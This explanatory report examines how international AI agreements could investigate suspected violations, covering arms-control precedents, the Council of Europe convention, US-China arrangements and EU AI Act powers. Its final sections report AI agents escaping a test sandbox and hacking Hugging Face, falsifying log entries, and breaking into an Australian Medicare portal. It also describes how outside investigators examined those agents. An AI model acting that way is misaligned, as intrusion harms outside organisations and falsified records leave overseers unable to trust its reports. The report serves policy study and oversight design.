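# Investigation and challenge mechanisms in international AI agreements, and whether they get used

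## What do fact-finding, inspection and challenge mean for AI?

Investigation and challenge mechanisms are the parts of an international agreement that deal with suspected violations by its parties, meaning the states, and organisations such as the European Union, that it legally binds. They set out who may raise a suspicion, who may investigate it, how far the investigators may go and what happens afterwards. Governments designed many of the existing mechanisms for treaties on nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons. Human rights, labour and environmental treaties have their own versions.

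Most fact-finding, inspection and challenge mechanisms for AI are still being designed. Researchers have proposed treaties that would limit the size of data centres or of the models trained in them, and have asked how one government could check that another was complying. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which is mainly about enforcing American export controls, still treats such agreements as something for the future. The vocabulary therefore comes from older treaties, and some of it needs adjusting to fit AI.

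### The basic terms

Monitoring means gathering information, whether by people or by instruments. A seismic station that records tremors is monitoring, and so is a camera pointed at a row of servers. Verification includes monitoring, but also a judgement about compliance. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London research centre, defines it as collecting and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying. That judgement belongs to governments. A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) accepted that international bodies may do the checking, but left "ultimate responsibility" for assessing compliance with the parties. If an inspector reports 20,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse, the parties still decide whether that is a violation.

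States can do some monitoring without anyone's permission, using "national technical means". These are a state's own tools for watching other states, such as satellites and signals intelligence, though UNIDIR and VERTIC note that the phrase is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services can find out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five such methods for AI: satellite and other remote imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. These methods can make a building look suspicious, but they reveal less about what the chips inside are doing, and the same researchers think rough energy readings may expose only large violations. Learning more usually requires asking questions or inspecting the site.

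In its widest sense, fact-finding is any official inquiry into what happened, with or without a site visit. Arms control officials often use the word more narrowly, for a mission that the parties or the UN send after an accusation that other means have failed to settle. Such a mission might only interview people outside the accused country, or it might search buildings much as inspectors would.

A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site, made on a schedule or within a yearly quota and not prompted by an accusation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays civilian, carries out these inspections constantly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an AI counterpart in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly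 to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. This needs no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot run continuously.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit prompted by suspicion of a violation, possibly at a site the inspected state never declared. The suspicion distinguishes it from the short-notice visits that many treaties also provide for, which carry no accusation and are meant to deter cheating. The IAEA calls its version a "special inspection". The UN panel found that challenge inspections are a frequent and fairly relaxed part of building confidence under some agreements, while states hardly ever use them under others.

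Unlike challenge inspections, even thorough routine inspections cover only what a state has chosen to declare. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts how the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting the country.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how to close that gap for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes inspections of suspect sites, guided by satellite images and open sources such as news reports. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can reliably find secret data centres, and would rather track the chips from the factory onwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would move AI chips into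 declared facilities and ban unmonitored clusters, so that finding a cluster anywhere else would itself be evidence of a breach. All three approaches would still need a challenge procedure. With chip tracking, for example, someone would have to go and look for any chips missing from the accounts.

Inspectors also see things unrelated to what they are checking, which is a large part of why states resist inspections. Managed access is a set of rules that lets the inspected side protect its secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. For example, the inspected side may cover equipment with a sheet, or set an X-ray machine's resolution too low to reveal a missile's design. For data centres, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests letting inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters, to check whether anyone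 has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment.

### From suspicion to response

In a hypothetical case, State A and State B have joined a treaty that requires them to declare their large data centres and caps the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Compute is the amount of computing work, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. State A's satellites have detected a hot, heavily cooled building in State B that State B has not declared. State A suspects that the building is a data centre being used to train a model above the limit.

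The two alleged violations need different proof. If inspectors find thousands of AI chips in the building, they have established that there is an undeclared data centre, but not that a training run took place there. The chips might have been answering customers' queries instead, so to prove the training run, the inspectors would need records of what the chips had been doing.

Multilateral treaties tend to set out steps of increasing political seriousness, so State A would not normally start by demanding entry. The table shows the usual pattern, drawn from accounts by UNIDIR and VERTIC and from VERTIC's *Guide to Fact-Finding Missions under the Ottawa Convention* (2002), which covers the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

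| Step | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | Any party; on minor matters, the treaty's secretariat | Either side, by ending the talks | The governments taking part |
| Clarification request | Any party | Nobody, though the accused party may answer poorly or not at all | The requesting party; all parties if it takes the matter further |
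| Fact-finding mission | A meeting of the parties, or a UN body | The parties, by withholding their votes; the accused state, where cooperation is voluntary | The body that sent the mission |
| Challenge inspection | Any party, by a request to the treaty's governing body | The governing body, by vote; the accused party, if it has a right of refusal | The governing body and the inspected party, often the requesting party too; some parts may stay secret |
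| Finding | The governing body, or a conference of all parties | Enough parties to prevent a decision | The parties |
| Response | The parties together, the UN Security Council, or a single party acting alone | Enough parties to prevent a decision; in the Council, any permanent member | The parties, to whom the violator reports what it has put right |

Not every treaty has every step. The mine-ban treaty goes from clarification to a fact-finding mission that may itself visit sites, and its deadlines show how fast such a process could move. If State A's treaty used the same procedure, State A would send its question through the UN Secretary-General, with "all appropriate information", and State B would have 28 days to answer. If the answer did not resolve the question, State A could ask for a special meeting. The other parties would have 14 days to respond, and if a third of them agreed, the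 Secretary-General would convene the meeting within another 14 days. A majority of those present and voting could then send up to nine experts, with at least 72 hours' notice to State B. The experts could spend up to 14 days in the country and up to seven at any one site.

Those allowances add up to 59 days between the question and the first inspector's arrival, not counting the meeting itself. Mines in the ground will probably still be there, but State B might have finished its training run by then or moved the work to other machines. An AI treaty that used this timetable would therefore need a way to preserve evidence in the meantime.

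The clarification step also has a drawback for State A, which must reveal some of what it knows to be taken seriously. Sharing satellite images, for example, would show State B how good State A's satellites are. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe this as a persistent problem for states that give intelligence to inspectors.

Under an approval vote, an inspection goes ahead only if the governing body's members vote for it, whereas under a stop vote it goes ahead unless they vote to block it. (The handbook calls these "green light" and "red light" procedures.) The difference matters most for governments that would rather stay out of the dispute, because abstaining helps State B under an approval vote and State A under a stop vote. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also raises the possibility of an international search warrant, which might need approval from an international judge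 appointed with the host country's consent. Other governments would then no longer make the decision, though State B would have had a say in choosing the judge.

State B can still resist an inspection after losing the vote. Some treaties would let it refuse entry. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not, and where a treaty makes an inspection compulsory, the other parties may treat refusal as a violation in itself and an implied admission of guilt. It is easier to delay the inspection, and UNIDIR and VERTIC mention excessive legalism and obstruction as ways to do so. They expect a challenge inspection to take longer to begin than an ordinary short-notice visit, which undermines the purpose of short notice.

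The state requesting an inspection can also abuse the procedure, either to embarrass the other state or to get a look at its technology. Some treaties therefore allow penalties for an unjustified request, such as making the accuser pay for the inspection. In their 2003 handbook, UNIDIR and VERTIC judged that parties had used challenge inspections infrequently and had not abused them. The lack of abuse is less reassuring because there were few inspections to abuse.

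All this assumes that the treaty has more than two parties. Scher and Thiergart mainly consider an agreement between the United States and China, which would have no neutral majority to send inspectors or rule on their findings. The bilateral commissions of American and Russian arms control met in private and could deadlock. If they did, the aggrieved side could only act alone, if necessary by leaving the treaty.

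### Security agreements and rights agreements

State A's complaint falls under a security agreement, which lets one state accuse another of breaking rules on chips, training runs or weapons. Other agreements, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, deal with harm to people from systems already in use. These raise different questions, as a second hypothetical case shows. A company in State B builds an AI system that ranks hospital patients by urgency. A hospital in State A uses it, the system ranks one patient far too low, and she suffers lasting harm.

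An investigator in this case would need to find out what the system did with the patient's details, whether the hospital's staff could have overruled it, what the company knew from its own tests, and whether other patients fared the same way. Counting the company's chips would reveal almost nothing about these questions. It is possible that nobody hid anything and that State B declared every data centre it has. Most of the relevant evidence is in the files of a hospital and a company in two different countries, so the investigator would need the power to demand documents from both, and someone able to interpret them.

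The standard of proof also differs. A treaty limit on chips or FLOP gives the parties a number to compare with a measurement, at least in principle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. In the patient's case, the harm has already happened and the dispute is about its cause. One bad ranking might come from a fault in the system, a typing error at the hospital or bad luck, and telling these apart may take hundreds of similar cases.

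The two kinds of agreement also differ in timing. A rights procedure usually starts after someone has been harmed. A security procedure has to be able to start earlier, on suspicion based on fragments of intelligence, because the UN panel wanted verification to detect a breach before it threatened an agreement's core security objectives.

This affects who should hold the trigger, meaning the person, body or event that can start a procedure. States are the obvious choice for a hidden data centre, since they own the satellites and bear the risk. Whistleblowers are an important exception, but in most treaties they would still need a government to take up what they know. Leaving the trigger with states works badly for the patient, because State A's government may never hear of her, or may not want a dispute with State B over one patient. She is an affected person, someone harmed or at risk of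 harm from a system the agreement covers, and she has the first evidence and the strongest reason to use it. Whether she can use it depends on standing, the legal right to start a procedure or file a complaint.

Under the security procedure set out above, the claimant cannot ask for clarification or request an inspection, and she has no right to a copy of the report. Some of this secrecy is deliberate, since governments share more when they expect discretion, but she can hardly use findings she cannot see to get compensation or have the system corrected. A rights procedure would more naturally begin with a complaint to the hospital, then go to a regulator or court in State A, and reach an international body only if those failed and the agreement provided one.

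The two kinds of agreement can overlap. The model that State B trained in secret could later be used in the hospital's system, and State A could take up its patient's injury as a dispute between governments. Investigators would still have to examine the breach and the injury separately, because proof that the model's training exceeded the compute limit would not show that the model caused her injury.

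## What can today's international AI agreements investigate?

Neither State A nor the injured patient could get an international investigation under the AI agreements that existed in late 2026. None of these agreements lets an international body visit a site or demand a document, though some let governments question each other. The most detailed, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, would require its parties to report on their own conduct and run supervisory bodies at home, but it has not entered into force.

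### The Council of Europe's Framework Convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Parties would have to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. The convention doesn't cap compute or require parties to declare data centres, so an inspector would have few quantities to check. Articles 23 to 29 set out its follow-up mechanisms.

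Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives from each party. The Conference can identify problems in how the treaty is working, recommend interpretations, hold public hearings and help parties settle disputes amicably. No article lets it open an inquiry into a party's conduct or send experts to a country. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on the treaty, says the Conference's recommendations are not legally binding, although parties should take them into account in good faith.

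A single aggrieved party cannot force the Conference to meet. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so at the request of a majority of the parties or of the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's governing body. The commentary is narrower and allows meetings only at the request of one of those two, but the treaty text should carry more weight. If the treaty had five parties, an aggrieved party would need two others to join its request to reach a majority.

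Under Article 24, each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and "periodically" after that. The report covers what the party has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private companies. The treaty has no procedure for checking these self-assessments. The Conference could partly fix this in its rules of procedure, for instance by having independent experts question governments about their reports. But it must adopt those rules by consensus, so a single party could block them.

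Any power to compel would have to come from national bodies. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". Whether those powers include entering a company's offices or seizing its test results depends on national law. The drafters wanted these bodies to be functionally independent of the government and legislature, but their commentary accepts oversight units inside government departments that supervise AI. Such a unit might find it awkward to investigate a system its own department bought.

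In the patient's case, suppose that State A and State B have both joined the treaty and it is in force. State A's oversight body could deal with the hospital but would have no authority over the company's files in State B. The treaty requires a party with several oversight bodies to help them cooperate with each other, but it creates no such duty between regulators in different countries.

State A's government could then ask State B's government what the company had known. Under Article 25, parties must exchange relevant information about AI's significant effects on human rights, but only "as appropriate". State B would face no deadline, whereas the mine-ban treaty's clarification procedure would give it 28 days. If State B's answer was poor, State A could declare a dispute under Article 29. The two governments would then have to seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful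 means they both chose. They could go to the Conference, but according to the commentary both would have to consent, and the Conference would only have a consultative role. The treaty names no court or arbitrator if the talks fail. If both states belonged to the EU, they would apply EU rules to each other instead.

State B would also risk little by refusing to cooperate. The Conference can restrict a party's participation only after that party has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's statute or, for a non-member, after the Committee of Ministers has broken off relations on similar grounds. Breaching the AI treaty does not by itself lead to either. State B could also leave the treaty with three to four months' notice.

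The treaty mostly does not cover the secret data centre. It excludes national defence entirely, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. However, the duty to exchange information still applies to research and expressly covers risks that have arisen there, which might help State A a little. If State B's laboratory discovered that its unreleased model was dangerous, State B might have to warn the other parties, even though none of them could ask to see the model. State B would still decide whether a warning was appropriate.

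Private companies are the most contested part of the treaty's scope. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a Global Public Policy Institute report, expects the treaty's exemptions, including one for most private-sector activity, to limit its effectiveness. "Exemption" is slightly too strong for the private-sector clause, because parties must still address the risks that companies create, though they can choose how by filing a declaration. The declarations listed in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) already differ. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures" without saying what they are. Whether the company fell within the remit of State B's oversight body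 would therefore depend partly on State B's declaration.

### Ratification, and "expressive hard law"

None of these mechanisms exist yet. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified in May 2026. That September, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) described the EU as the first party and put the treaty's total signatures at 21. The Dutch database showed the same status in October. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

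Fifteen of the other signatories are Council of Europe member states, among them the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The remaining five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed separately. China has not signed either, and since it took no part in the negotiations, it would need an invitation approved by all existing parties.

Even if four more ratifications came soon, the treaty's follow-up mechanism would start slowly. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if the last of the four came on 15 January 2027, it would enter into force on 1 May 2027. The Conference would then have until May 2028 to agree its rules, and the first parties would have until May 2029 to submit their reports.

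Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law". According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, he means that the convention has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal, because its institutions have not started work. Governments that sign can say they support the first binding AI treaty without having to change their laws straight away. Signing still has some legal effect, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before they ratify it.

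The count of twenty-one signatures and one ratification fits this account fairly well, since it is what one would expect if signing were easy and ratifying hard. The one ratification came from the party that already had a detailed AI law. The United States also fits, as it signed in 2024 and President Trump has since declared that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

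But slow ratification is weak evidence of insincerity. Parliaments and ministries take time, as Portfolio also acknowledges, and two years is not long for a treaty that may require new domestic law. Norway fits poorly with the theory that governments signed only for appearances. It has not ratified, but on the day it signed, it committed itself to applying the treaty's obligations to private companies, which it didn't need to do just to look good. Switzerland was still discussing its route to ratification in September 2026. If both countries ratify in the next year or two, ordinary delay will seem the better explanation for their slowness.

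Portfolio's article offers another reason for the hesitation. Once the treaty is in force, the Conference would interpret it and monitor how governments carry it out, which could gradually narrow their freedom to regulate. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, examined the draft treaty and similarly expected the reporting duty, peer pressure and a "dynamic interpretation" by the Conference to bring progress over time. The committee and the reluctant governments may both be overestimating the Conference, which cannot issue binding decisions. It also cannot investigate whether a government's report is true, and peer pressure works better when governments have reliable information about each other.

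For the same reason, Jimoh's label would still partly fit after the treaty enters into force. Much of the treaty's softness is in its articles, which a fifth ratification would not change, although Portfolio presents the treaty as soft in practice because its institutions have not started work. Ratification would add a duty under international law to have a working domestic oversight body. For someone like the patient, that could matter more than anything the Conference does.

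### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have agreed to less in writing than the Council of Europe has, although they have been talking more. During President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, which is nearly identical, though the American text uses "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses AI.

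These are single sentences in longer summaries of the visit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Neither sentence defines "incident", which might cover a cyberattack by a criminal using a Chinese model, an American company's system that has escaped its developer's control, or an accident involving a military drone. Neither text sets a deadline for a government to report an incident or answer a question about one.

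The channel's broad purpose resembles that of a nuclear hotline. VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster, describes it as a way to stop incidents or misunderstandings from growing into national security crises. If State A found AI agents on servers in State B breaking into its hospitals' networks, it could use such a channel to alert State B quickly and ask it to shut them down. State B might reply that a private company had lost control of the agents and that its own army was not involved. State A could not verify this through the channel. The reply might still be useful in the first few hours, when the main danger is a hasty reaction, but it would not establish who was responsible.

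By mid-November the channel was still not working. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed the emergency mechanism in September, but that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides would use the November Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. Shared testing methods would be a modest step towards verification because the two governments could compare results. Without access to each other's models, however, each would have to take the other's results on trust.

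Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue under the two countries' existing economic and trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge, and said they had already held a first session. This gives the dialogue senior leadership and regular meetings, but may also expose it to disputes over tariffs and chips.

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that American and Chinese officials held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima later that year that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That earlier Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed. An informal channel can end when the officials who run it leave, and it has no treaty body to monitor whether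 it continues.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report carried by WGCU, found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

On the same day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, he first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but later spoke only of "major" military actions and operations. A drone that chose its own target would breach the broader rule, but might be permissible under the narrower one if a person had launched the operation.

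VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks, so no text settles which rule the presidents meant. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard even with an agreed text. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher, but only command records might show whether an officer approved a strike or merely watched a machine approve it, and neither army is likely to share those records.

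For now, either government can raise a concern with the other, but no published text obliges the other to answer. No third country or international organisation takes part in the arrangement. The G20 leaders' summit, scheduled for December 2026 in Miami, gives the two governments another chance to put something in writing. A short text that defined an incident, named a contact on each side and set a deadline for a first reply would turn the channel into a basic clarification procedure.

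### UN, G7 and military instruments

The remaining instruments have wider membership but involve even less investigation. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. Each year they assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but their mandate excludes military uses. The panel could review the published evidence on hospital ranking systems, and its conclusions might help the patient's lawyers. However, it has no right to the company's records and does not rule on individual cases.

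In the same resolution, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments and others compare their approaches. It set the first two sessions for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. A state could complain there about another state's conduct, but the other state would not have to reply.

The G7's Hiroshima Process deals with companies directly. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a reporting framework for it. Developers that choose to take part answer a questionnaire on topics such as how they assess risks and secure their models. The OECD publishes the answers but has no power to inspect a company's files to check them. The answers could still help an investigator who has such powers from another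 source, because they record what a company claimed on a particular date.

The widest political process on military AI is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Reuters counted 35 signatories to the declaration among the 85 countries attending the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. The United States and China did not sign. The declaration sets out non-binding principles, such as keeping humans responsible for AI-powered weapons. Signatories can share information about their national oversight if they wish, but they have not agreed to let anyone inspect it.

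Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, are closer to treaty-making. Their group of government experts had a mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even if the group agreed on every element, governments would still have to negotiate and ratify a text before any state had a new duty to answer questions about its weapons. The consensus rule also lets any participating state, including one developing such weapons, block provisions on inspection.

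### Powers by agreement

The table covers only formal powers. Governments can always ask each other questions through diplomacy, and national regulators may have strong powers under their own laws.

| Agreement | Legal status in late 2026 | Who can ask a question | Who must answer | Can anyone visit a site or compel evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Binding once in force; one of five ratifications | Any party; the Conference, through the reports | Each party, in periodic reports; other information only "as appropriate" | No international body; national oversight bodies, if national law allows |
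| US-China incident channel | Political commitment; not operational in mid-November | Either government | No published duty | No |
| US-China "joint guardrails" and human control of military decisions | Announced orally, with no published text | Either government | No published duty | No |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly mandate | The panel, as part of its research | Nobody | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | General Assembly mandate | Participants | Nobody | No |
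| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Voluntary | The OECD, by questionnaire | Nobody; companies choose whether to take part | No |
| REAIM declaration | Non-binding; 35 signatories in February 2026 | Any signatory, informally | Nobody | No |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Mandate to draft elements of an instrument | Participating states, in debate | Nobody | No |

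## Who has investigated AI developers across borders so far?

There was no treaty procedure for investigating AI developers in 2026, so investigators relied on other means. The European Commission used a new law, two research organisations worked at a developer's invitation, and Australia used its own server logs and a parliamentary committee.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a working multi-state regime. Under it, the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models on behalf of 27 countries. These models, like those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and other businesses build them into their products. Most leading developers are based outside the EU. Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

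Before then, the Commission had fewer powers under the act and depended on developers to volunteer access to their models. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model. The Commission had also met four or five times with Anthropic, another American developer, without getting access to its Mythos model. Only Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos directly.

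| Power | What it allows | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A panel of independent scientists warns the AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU | None |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission asks a developer for documents and other information | Yes, from late August |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission, or experts it appoints, tests the model | None |
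| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The Commission tells a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Fines (Article 101) | The Commission fines a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

These powers resemble the arms control steps from clarification to response, except that governments do not vote on each step. The Commission must consult a board of member states before an evaluation, but it doesn't need the board's approval. Article 94 gives developers procedural rights, including a chance to be heard before a decision goes against them.

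An information request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, and can ask to use it remotely or see its source code. An alert from the scientific panel can also lead to an evaluation, even if nobody has been harmed. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined €600 million for ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation.

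The Commission's powers over models do not include searching a developer's offices. Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and interview people only for certain AI systems, such as a product a developer builds on its own model. To find out what happened during an internal test, the Commission would have to ask for the logs and rely on the threat of a fine to ensure they were complete.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq gives the date as the 29th, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the 24th. The 24th is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* was already online on the 26th.

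The Commission sent one set of requests to unnamed developers, asking about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the recipients included Chinese companies, and by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 firms. Arab48 says those replies were about safety, so it may have merged the two sets. No international AI agreement lets anyone formally question American and Chinese developers at once.

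It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls information requests legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports that the AI Office headed these requests "Simple request for information". Under the act's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. If "simple" means the same thing for models, the Commission started with the milder kind of request.

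Two of the recipients were OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concerned incidents in which the companies' AI agents had hacked outside organisations. (An agent is a model set up to carry out a multi-step task using tools such as a web browser.) The AI Office had already read the companies' voluntary disclosures and judged them insufficient.

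Legal experts dispute whether the act covers these incidents. The likely difficulty is that its duties fall on developers that place models on the EU market, and most of the agents in OpenAI's case ran on a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Bello (2026) argues in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that this is a general problem, since developers often use their most capable models internally before or instead of releasing them. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. Her argument is somewhat stronger for the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was publicly available.

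As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of an evaluation, a corrective order or a fine. An evaluation could still be in progress, because the Commission doesn't have to announce every step.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies are American, so no foreign government was the victim. The case still shows how much access outsiders can have to a developer that allows it.

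In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, apparently without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

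OpenAI's staff made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about other suspicious activity the day before. They found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Meanwhile, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

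OpenAI had missed earlier chances to see the problem. It acknowledged in its later technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a server that supplied software to the test environment. OpenAI took the server offline and added restrictions, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. An outside inspector who saw the June alert might have pressed for a longer halt, but no agreement required OpenAI to share the alert with an inspector.

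Several investigations followed. Hugging Face published its own technical post-mortem, which Fortune (2026) covered in late July. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help its lawyers and check its main findings. OpenAI also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the investigation's terms in unusual detail. On 29 July the two organisations and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, and collaboration between agents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the benchmark had contributed.

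Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' activity for it, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much fuller set. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

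They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had encrypted it and says its own researchers could not access it either. The visitors also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, although they could ask for more data. The text was too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model made errors and that its reviews of the agents were often too charitable.

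The records were not entirely reliable either. METR estimates that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases it found were small-scale tests. This could be a problem for future inspectors, because logs are much weaker evidence if the system under investigation can edit them.

METR had published its own view of what such an investigation should cover on 28 July, a day before it agreed the terms. Three of its topics are missing from them:

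- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training.

The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI set the period under investigation as well. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, gives it as 7 to 13 July in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR's fuller account gives a start date of 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's handling of the earlier alerts was therefore left to its own report.

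Both reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the outside analysis was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims, whereas OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the broad terms of the engagement.

### The Medicare portal

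The second incident did cross a border. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and ministers described the impact as minor.

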